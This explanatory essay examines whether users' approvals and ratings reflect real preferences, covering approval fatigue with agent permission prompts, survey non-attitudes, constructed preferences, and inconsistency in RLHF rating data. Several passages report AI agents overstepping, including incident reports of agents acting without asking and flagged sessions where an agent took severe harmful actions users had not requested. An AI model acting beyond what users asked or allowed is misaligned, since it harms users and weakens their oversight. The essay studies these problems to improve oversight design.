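An approval rate of 97% can come from users who read every request and find 97% of them acceptable, or from users who read one in ten, accept 70% of those, and approve the rest unread (0.07 + 0.9 = 0.97). The rate also leaves out people who have turned off permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

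To tell agreement from inattention, researchers need requests that an attentive person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

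This is strong evidence that people can approve almost anything, but it probably overstates how careless users are with their own work, because the testers had none of their own files at risk. The decline may also be partly due to who reached fifty prompts, since those people may have clicked quickly from the beginning. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was testing a product that replaces the prompts.

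People did considerably better in an experiment with plainer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the tasks required and 7 that went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action allowed 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the others, so they must have been paying some attention. That works out to approving about 73% of all 18 requests.

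Even the 40.3% doesn't measure carelessness, because people can want things they didn't ask for. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. These people had nothing of their own at stake either, so stakes can't explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers. The everyday language of the requests probably helped. Objectionable requests were also common, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one among many routine prompts. After fifty harmless requests, it's natural to assume the next one will be harmless too. Yan's simulated day was too short to test for this effect.

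Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 81.4% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, partly because some of the later participants weren't assigned at random, but it suggests that a user who asks to be consulted won't necessarily examine each request closely.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls users' loss of attention to approval requests "approval fatigue". Researchers had already found similar behavior with software warnings. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they were repeated, and Android users paid little attention to permission requests. In their own survey of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default,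 and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care when answering such questions, so the true figures may be worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. That sample is tiny, but the habit is worrying because the saved rule stays in force long after the user's impatience has passed. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

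Many approval requests are also too hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. More motivation wouldn't help a user who can see only the script's name. The reports show that some careless-looking approvals come from people who had no way to make an informed choice, though they can't establish how common such prompts are.

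Developers can reduce both problems by asking less often and explaining more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that work inside a *sandbox*, an isolated area that limits the harm they can do. Anthropic found that sandboxing removed 84% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Other agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. For the hotel booking, one request that states the dates, the total price and the cancellation terms is better than separate requests to open the website, fill in the form and submit it.

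### Detecting careless answers

A fast reply is the most obvious warning sign, but an expert who has seen a command a hundred times can judge it at a glance. Of the 20 studies of answering speed in Roberts and colleagues' review, 10 found what the theory predicts and 8 found the opposite. Speed may be more informative when combined with other facts. *Response-order effects in questionnaires* mentions a suggestion that options gain most from being listed early among less educated people who finish quickly.

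False alarms are common even with a fairly good test for careless answers. Suppose 10% of answers are careless, and a test based on speed flags 80% of those but also 20% of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 80 careless ones and 180 careful ones, so about 69% of the flags are wrong. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever careless answers are in the minority. An assistant can reduce it by looking for replies that came too fast for anyone to have read the message. Most adults need around fifteen seconds to read sixty unfamiliar words, so a user who approves them after one second can't have read them. An equally fast approval of a familiar request is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

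Asking the same question in reverse reveals people who say yes to everything. But a user who wants to be both "close to the centre" and "away from the centre" may not be reading the questions, or may want a quiet street within walking distance of the museum. Krosnick and Presser also point out that reversals often need the word "not", which people misread, and that averaging the two answers puts habitual yes-sayers in the middle of the scale, where most of them don't belong. Reversed questions would also irritate a family using an assistant.

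Attention checks are questions with a hidden instruction, such as to tick a particular box. Roberts and colleagues report that removing people who fail can make survey estimates more reliable, and that the checks may make people more attentive afterwards. Anthropic's dangerous command was an attention check for approvals. Using one in someone's real project would be a bad idea, because users who refused the fake request would lose time, and once they knew that some requests were fake, they might take the real ones less seriously. It's better to run such tests with volunteers and use the results to redesign the prompts.

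A survey researcher can drop suspicious respondents, but an assistant booking a hotel for a family still has to help them. If their answers seem careless, the assistant should do a quick check before paying, such as pointing out that the room can't be refunded, rather than accuse them or repeat the whole form.

### Whether users take more care than respondents

The best reason to doubt that survey findings about low effort apply to assistants is that users have more at stake than survey respondents, and some evidence supports this. In Conrad and Schober's experiments, people who needed a definition to look up a rent checked the definition about twice as often as people answering a survey question. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual action but reject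 39% of the plans it shows them. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people who rejected that many can't have been approving everything by reflex.

Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Anthropic found that interruptions rise over the same period, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Many of these users have apparently stopped checking each step and now watch for problems instead, which may be a better use of their attention.

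Users who want a good result may still not want to answer questions. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that constant approvals defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A user who cares about the task may click through the prompts to get it done. Serious mistakes also get through when people are working on their own projects. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic classifier. Users chose their own mode and the sample covers only flagged sessions, so the gap may not be due to the approvals.

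Users are likely to answer carefully when they can see a question's consequences, and much less carefully when they can't. An assistant can therefore help by stating the consequences in the question. For example, a parent making a booking can easily answer "Standard or flexible rate?" without thinking, but "Save $40, or keep the right to cancel if your son falls ill?" gives them a reason to stop and think.

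## Answers given without a settled preference

A parent who stops to think about the flexible rate may still have no settled view of it. Suppose they choose "flexible" on Monday and "standard" on Thursday, although neither the prices nor their plans have changed. The assistant may have asked badly, or the parent may have answered carelessly. The parent may also never have had a firm preference.

People often change their answers between surveys. Zaller and Feldman (1987) estimated in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that when interviewers repeat a typical political question a few months later, only about half of the public give the same answer. Researchers disagree about why answers change, and the explanation matters to an assistant because it determines what asking a user again would achieve.

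### No opinion, mixed opinions or a new one

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had answered by tossing coins, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion on the matter and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*.

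Converse's best evidence was that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. He suggested that the public consisted of one group with fixed opinions and another that guessed. This model fit the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, and somewhat less well for the other questions.

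If a share *h* of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss coins, then

share on the same side twice = h + (1 − h) / 2.

For the typical question this share was 0.65, so *h* would be 0.3, and 70% of people would be guessing. A quarter of the guessers would still take the same side three times in a row by luck. These lucky guessers would make up 17.5% of the public, so more than a third of the people who looked consistent would have no opinion. The two-group model is too simple for most questions, but it shows why even three identical answers don't prove that someone has a preference.

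Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people's attitudes were stable and the questions were vague. Misunderstanding does explain some changed answers. But Converse had found that people who raised a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it than others did. If vague wording were the only problem, it should have affected them too, unless their interest also helped them understand the questions.

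Zaller and Feldman thought that people usually have several conflicting opinions on an issue. They analysed a telephone survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom answered again in June. It covered three policy questions, including whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. Half of the respondents described what came to mind before giving their answer, and half did so afterwards. Those who described their thoughts first made about four relevant comments per question. Depending on the question, 37% to 54% gave reasons on both sides within one interview, and 61% to 79% did so across the two interviews.

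One teacher told the interviewer in May that he wanted more government spending because education was in crisis. In June he wanted cuts because the government was too big, and he didn't mention schools. He evidently had opinions both times, but different ones came to mind. Another respondent gave much the same mixture of reasons in both interviews and still changed his answer. He had opinions too, but he may have picked his answer more or less at random.

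In 1987, Zaller and Feldman suspected that a single dominant consideration usually settles the answer. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), they assumed more generally that people answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads, which is the same basic idea as belief sampling.

In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic emphasized the method of asking and argued that people often build a preference while being asked about it. Researchers call the result a *constructed preference*. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat a comparison from earlier work, that preferences are more like something built, as in architecture, than something uncovered, as in archaeology.

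### When choosing and pricing disagree

The main evidence for constructed preferences is the *preference reversal*. Someone prefers A to B when asked one way and B to A when asked another. In the classic version, one bet offers a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, treat choosing and pricing as equivalent ways of measuring preference, so both should produce the same ranking.

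Researchers have two main explanations for preference reversals. One is *compatibility*, meaning that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so the size of the prize counts for more when people name a price. The other is *prominence*, meaning that when people choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on whatever they consider most important. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people to compare cleaner air with better consumer goods. Cleaner air did relatively well when people chose between the two, and consumer goods did when people said how much they would pay for each.

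A parent choosing between two hotels could do the same. They might pick the quiet one because their child's sleep matters most. If the assistant then asks how much they would pay for each, they might name a higher figure for the central hotel, because the savings on taxi fares are easy to put in dollars.

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone asks again:

| Account | Same question, similar circumstances | Same question after a new consideration comes to mind | Prices instead of a choice |
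|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude (Converse) | Two-way answers match about half the time | No change in how often they match | Reversals in both directions |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | Answers match if similar ideas come to mind | Answers move towards the new consideration | Answers change if pricing brings different ideas to mind |
| Constructed preference (Slovic) | Answers usually match | Answers may move | Many people shift in the same direction |

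Random answering alone can't explain preference reversals, because the shifts are systematic, but that pattern is visible only across many people. If one parent chooses the quiet hotel and then puts a higher price on the central one, any of the three accounts could explain it. All three can also be true of the same person, who may have no opinion about pillows, mixed feelings about location and a firm dislike of shared bathrooms.

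Asking people to think first doesn't necessarily make their answers steadier. In Zaller and Feldman's data, the correlation between the May and June answers ranged from .46 to .63 among people who discussed the question before answering, and from .58 to .77 among those who answered first. Perhaps thinking aloud brought up extra considerations that differed each time, or people who had justified their answer in May may have remembered it better in June. An assistant shouldn't assume that asking a user to "take a moment to consider what matters to you" will produce an answer that lasts.

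### "No preference" and "you decide"

Many experienced survey researchers have advised including a "no opinion" option, which seems sensible if some people have no opinion. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested this advice with nine experiments in three household surveys, comparing questions with and without the option.

If Converse was right that people without real opinions answer at random, leaving out the "no opinion" option should make answers less consistent. Suppose that 20% of people would choose "no opinion" if they could, and that the other 80% repeat their answers 90% of the time. If the first group has to guess between two answers instead, the share of repeated answers falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Guessers also shouldn't react when researchers change a part of the question that matters to people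 with real views. Krosnick and colleagues tested both predictions and found that omitting the option didn't make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to such changes.

They also found that "no opinion" appealed most to people who had less education or put little effort into answering. More people chose it late in a survey and when they could answer in secret instead of aloud. These are mostly the conditions in which Krosnick expected satisficing. Some respondents apparently had a view, or could have worked one out, and chose "no opinion" to avoid the effort.

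In the experiments, leaving out the "don't know" option did no measurable harm to the answers as a group. This seriously challenges the advice always to offer the option, but the experiments can't show which of the extra answers were worth having, and they don't mean that everyone has an opinion about everything. Andersen and colleagues found that a "don't know" button sharply reduced the number of people giving opinions on invented organisations, about which nobody could have had a view beforehand. Consistent answers don't necessarily reflect an earlier preference either, if people construct them in much the same way each time.

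An assistant has a better reason than a survey researcher to let people say they have no preference. A researcher mostly loses an answer when someone picks "no opinion", but an assistant booking a hotel can treat "you decide" as an instruction and finish the job. Without that option, a parent who doesn't care which floor the room is on has to choose one anyway, and the assistant may remember that choice as a preference for every later trip.

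"No preference" is ambiguous. A parent who gives that answer when choosing between two rooms may like both equally, be unable to tell them apart, or care a good deal but want to get back to packing. The assistant can find out which by offering replies that state what will happen next, such as "Either is fine, book the cheaper one" and "Show me how they differ". A user who picks the first has made only a limited decision about price, while one who picks the second wants help and should not be treated as indifferent.

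For minor details, the assistant should offer "you decide" freely, since a careless reply does little harm. When a wrong choice would do a lot of harm, the results of Krosnick and colleagues are a reason not to make "you decide" the easiest button to press. The assistant can still list it below the other options, with a description of what the assistant would choose.

### Ratings that may not express preferences

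Developers face the same problem when they ask people to rate outputs for RLHF. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's ratings and much less into checking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They accept that many comparisons are straightforward, for example when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters may be forming a view for the first time. They divide responses into four types:

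| Type | What the rater is doing | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having any preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret it cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading | Fix the task or screen the raters |
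| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, even if it isn't firm | Train on it |

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person answers consistently when the substance of the question stays the same. A *temporal* test repeats an identical item later. A *framing* test changes the wording but not the meaning, and an *order* test swaps the positions of two responses. A *cross-item* test compares a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. For the first three, the basic measure is

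consistency = repeated items with matching answers / all repeated items.

One suggestion is to count scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as a match. For a choice between two responses, tossing a coin would produce a result near 0.5.

Ghafouri and colleagues link low temporal consistency to non-attitudes and low framing consistency to constructed preferences, but neither link is firm. Zaller and Feldman's teacher would fail a temporal test even though he had plenty of opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that the types overlap, and in practice they use an item's content to decide which type fits. Passing the tests also doesn't make a rating valid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

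### How often the ratings were inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their approach to two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains people's scores for how harmful requests to an AI are. In each dataset, the researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

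| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates are less informative than they look. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had practically identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses and may have had good reason to prefer one. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers count. In a wider count in an appendix, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, or about 55%.

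The PluriHarms figure has a different flaw, in that it counts many sensible answers as inconsistent. In four of the seven pairs of requests, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so their scores should differ. By the classification in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps came from people who had scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

The three pairs of requests that differed only in wording give a better test. Of 281 pairs of scores, 70.8% were within 15 points and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Results varied widely by topic. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Some of this inconsistency may come from lack of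 knowledge, since most people can't easily tell that two technical descriptions of reactor controls mean the same thing. The researchers also ran a small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent requests scores at least 15 points apart.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

The paper's most memorable example comes from PRISM. Someone wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and on three occasions the same person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100. It belongs to a set of 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand:

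| Classification | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but not firm | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points |

The greeting counted as a non-attitude, as did an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt), which one person scored 89 one time and 15 another. A chatbot's neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Their examples of artefacts include a chatbot reply that just repeated the user's message and scored 47 and 1. The only genuine case was a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which scored 63 and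 85.

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the table leaves out every repeated item that someone scored consistently. It therefore doesn't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sample is also tiny, and the greeting's three scores alone could account for three of the pairs.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and took the close match between content and type as support for their scheme. But they had classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the match largely resulted from their own criteria. The three scores for the greeting may also have other explanations, such as the person using the scale differently each time or comparing the reply with whatever they had just read. Still,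 a developer would learn very little about human values by training on those scores.

### Harm labels that changed

To see whether inconsistency affects training data, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how widely each person's PluriHarms scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how widely the same person's scores varied across randomly chosen requests:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group.

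A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's scores. Most people's ratios were below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The half with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −.65. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by recruiting different people.

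The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and labelled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above the middle of the scale. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to an appendix, labels changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the number of requests the percentage is based on, so readers can't check how these counts relate to it.

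A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, because nobody knows the correct answers. The measure also penalises people who make distinctions. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 20 and a plan for stalking 95 will have more variation within that theme than someone who rates both 95, but the first person may be reading more carefully. The simulation does show that the choice of raters can change which requests a model learns to treat as harmful. That matters when panels are small, even if it's unclear which raters a developer should trust.

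### Whether a better statistical model would be enough

Developers could try to handle these inconsistencies with existing statistical models, which can give each rater an individual error rate, allow for difficult items and put less weight on unreliable scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could, in principle, absorb whatever pattern the inconsistencies have, but they argue that the four types still need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference contains some if the developer knows how the question was put. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, whereas standard models treat errors as evenly scattered.

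Neither reply refutes the objection. A model can include a term for leniency and, like Converse's 1964 model, a group of people who guess. But even a very flexible model can't determine from one score whether the person would give the same score tomorrow. Most widely used preference datasets contain few repeat ratings of the same output by the same person, so they lack the information the model would need. Better models and repeated questions therefore complement each other, but developers have mostly worked on the models.

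Repeating some questions need not cost much. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their first score. They also recommend an "unsure" option. Judging by Krosnick and colleagues' experiments, some raters would probably choose it to save effort. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest tracking the option's use, and doing so for each person would help to reveal this.

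Nobody has shown that filtering or weighting ratings in this way improves a *reward model*, the model that learns to predict people's ratings and then guides training, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as an open question. They also accept that some inconsistency is harmless. Someone who prefers one response to another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable.

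### When one user's answer changes

Ghafouri and colleagues want 15 to 20 repeated items from each rater before judging how consistent that person is. A family choosing a hotel is unlikely to answer twenty questions twice, so when one of their answers changes, an assistant usually has to respond without knowing why.

A user's reasons can help an assistant interpret a changed answer. In Zaller and Feldman's survey, people who gave their reasons after answering were more likely to repeat their answer if they also repeated their reasons. Depending on the question, 73% to 89% of those who repeated none of their reasons gave the same answer in both interviews, compared with all of those who repeated three or more, though there were only 11 to 13 such people per question. So if a parent switches from the quiet hotel to the central one, asking what made them change may be more useful than asking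 which they prefer. They might say that a grandmother who can't walk far is now coming, in which case their plans have changed and the new answer is probably a good one. If they mentioned motorbikes on Monday and museums on Thursday, they have two concerns that favor different hotels.

In that case the assistant should show the user examples instead of asking another abstract question. Before payment, it could show a quiet hotel and a central one so that the user can consider both concerns at once. People can rank the same options differently when they choose, rate or name a price. Since the assistant is about to book one hotel, it's better to ask the user to choose between them than to ask for a rating of quietness from 1 to 10 and work out a booking from that. The examples will also influence the answer, so the assistant should show a good hotel of each kind, not an excellent quiet one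 and a poor central one.

Some parents will know what they want only after living with a decision for a while. Simon and colleagues note that people's preferences often change as they decide. The assistant can make the first choice reversible by booking a room with free cancellation and telling the parent the last date to change it. If that room costs $15 more, the assistant should say so, because the parent may decide they are sure enough to book the cheaper one.

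Sometimes the parent looks at both hotels and still has no preference. More questions would only produce more answers like the score of 50 for "Hi there!", so the assistant should name a default and give its reason: "I'll book the quiet one because it's $20 cheaper, unless you tell me otherwise by six." If the parent doesn't reply, the assistant can book only if it already had permission to. As with an accepted recommendation, it shouldn't record the booking as a preference for quiet hotels.

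## Estimating what a user wants from an answer

Other parents do have a preference, and some will tap "quiet" when the assistant offers "quiet" and "central". But some people who want a central hotel would also tap "quiet", because it comes first and they stop reading there. The assistant therefore has to estimate how likely it is that someone who taps "quiet" wants a quiet hotel.

### Working backwards from an answer

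Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, does this. For each thing the user might want (each *intent*), the assistant multiplies two probabilities:

P(intent, given the answer) ∝ P(intent) × P(answer, given the intent, the options and their order)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant calculates the product for every intent, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. The first factor is the *prior probability*, how likely the intent was before the user answered. The second is the *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer from a person with that intent who sees that question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) applies the same rule after every answer to update an estimate of what respondents want. An assistant that believes every answer users tap also has a response model, one in which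 everyone reads the options and reports truthfully.

Suppose that 40% of similar families want a quiet hotel and 60% a central one. "Quiet" comes first on the list, 30% of users take the first option unread, and the rest report truthfully. Families who want quiet will always choose "quiet", whether they read the list or not. Families who want a central hotel will choose "quiet" 30% of the time. So

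P(wants quiet, given "quiet") = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69.

The answer is useful evidence, but almost a third of the families who give it want the other hotel. "Central", on the other hand, settles the matter, because only someone who read the list and wanted a central hotel would choose the second option. (Real thumbs slip. If 1% of those who read the list tap the wrong option, a family that chose "central" still has a 0.7% chance of wanting quiet.)

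The assistant could ask again with "central" listed first. By the same reasoning, a second "quiet" would establish that the user wants "quiet", provided that careless users' second answers don't depend on their first. But users who recognise the question may look for the word they tapped before, just to get past it. If half of those who didn't read properly the first time do this and the other half now read properly, the probability that the user wants "quiet" is only 0.82.

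Some users can also lapse more often than others. If the same 30% lapse every time, repeating the question in the same order doesn't help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) assumes each user has a hidden level of attentiveness, estimates it from their votes on chatbot responses and filters out the less attentive users. It suggests that attention may also drop when responses are long.

| The user's answers | Assumption about lapses | Probability of wanting quiet |
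|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | 30% take the top option | 0.69 |
| "Quiet" twice, same order | A fresh 30% chance each time | 0.88 |
| "Quiet" twice, same order | The same people lapse both times | 0.69 |
| "Quiet" twice, order swapped | Careless users always take the top option | 1 |
| "Quiet" twice, order swapped | Half of the careless users repeat their answer | 0.82 |
| "Quiet", then "central" after the swap | Careless users always take the top option | 0.40 |

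In the last row, the user has chosen the top option twice, and the probability returns to its starting value. An assistant that trusted the latest answer would have booked the central hotel with some confidence.

### The response model behind RLHF

Developers who train reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If *r* is the score that the reward model gives a response, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

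When the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. They choose it 73% of the time when it's one point ahead and 95% when it's three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) review the statistics of RLHF and describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and often different from one person to the next. The Bradley-Terry model simplifies this by assuming that every response has one score and that only the difference between two scores matters. It also assumes that people make mistakes mostly when the scores are close. The formula has no term for the order of the responses, the wording of the question or the person answering, so a developer who pools everyone's votes also assumes that everyone has the same tastes. The model also can't describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

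The formula doesn't allow for careless votes either. Suppose everyone who reads both responses prefers A, but 30% of users pick whichever comes first, and the order is random. A then gets 85% of the votes, which the formula converts to a difference of only 1.7 points, so A looks moderately better even though every attentive reader found it clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that someone who tosses a coin because they have no opinion looks just like someone with a real but weak preference.

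Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response may be wrong, just less bad than the other.

### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way a response model assumes, instead of building a model that better fits how people choose.

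Their participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by its *partial return*, the points the van collected along the way, or by its *regret*, the points the route lost compared with the best possible play. Regret also takes into account where the van ends up.

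Partial return and regret can favour different routes. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a partial return of −2. The van is now nine moves away and can finish with at most 39 points. Route B goes three moves towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, but the van can still finish with 44, the best possible score. Route A is better by one point on partial return, but Route B is better by five points on regret. Using these differences in the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer who assumes people choose by partial return expects 73% of them to choose A, while one who assumes they choose by regret expects 99% to choose B.

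Most RLHF research assumes that people compare an AI's attempts at a task by partial return, the total reward in the part they see. This assumption hardly matters for single replies, but it could matter for agents with long tasks. Someone comparing two half-finished attempts to book a trip might look at what each agent has booked so far, or at how well placed each one is to finish.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group or a group pushed towards one of the two rules. In one experiment, the screen showed each route's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate the figure and practised with feedback. A follow-up trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a different game, set in space. In the last experiment, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which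 path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group pushed towards it.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
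| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the figure and training them both worked for either rule within the same game. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants in that group found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return. Rewording the question had a reliable effect only for partial return. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question written to promote a third rule instead pushed people's choices significantly towards regret. Developers who reword a question should therefore check how the new wording affects people's answers.

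These groups were small. Nine or ten people made hundreds of choices, but the significance tests treat each choice as independent evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. The results therefore describe people who understood the game, and many ordinary users might respond differently.

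### Better measurement or leading questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals. That distinction is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had told everyone what earned points. Even there, the two kinds of training did different things. People who had learned partial return had to say which path had the higher score so far, rather than which they preferred. This was arithmetic, and they could answer correctly while thinking the other path was better.

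Training people in partial return probably led many of them away from their own judgement. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The corresponding figure for people trained in regret was 6.3. The control groups' choices had also matched regret more often than partial return, so training in regret seems mostly to have helped people apply a standard they already held.

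After the training in partial return, people's choices matched the assumed model much more closely, yet reward functions learned from those choices produced near-optimal play less often than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of comparisons in which one route ended early. When they added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, performance improved for every group.

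With a real family, nobody knows the true scores. An assistant could teach them to judge hotels by distance from the museum, and their choices would then fit its model very well without revealing anything about motorbikes. Paid raters are in a similar position, because developers tell them in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, as D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*

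*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may be playing: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence, or exercising an authority of their own. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the right model for each. A developer could then train raters to find factual errors, where there is a right answer, and let them judge for themselves whether a reply to a grieving user is too cheerful.

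### Ratings or comparisons

A response model also has to suit the format of the question. Developers generally prefer comparisons to ratings, partly because they believe comparisons are easier to answer consistently. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course and 720 items, each with two chatbot responses. Everyone judged the same items in both formats at different times. For ratings, they scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparisons, they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. Two people judged each item.

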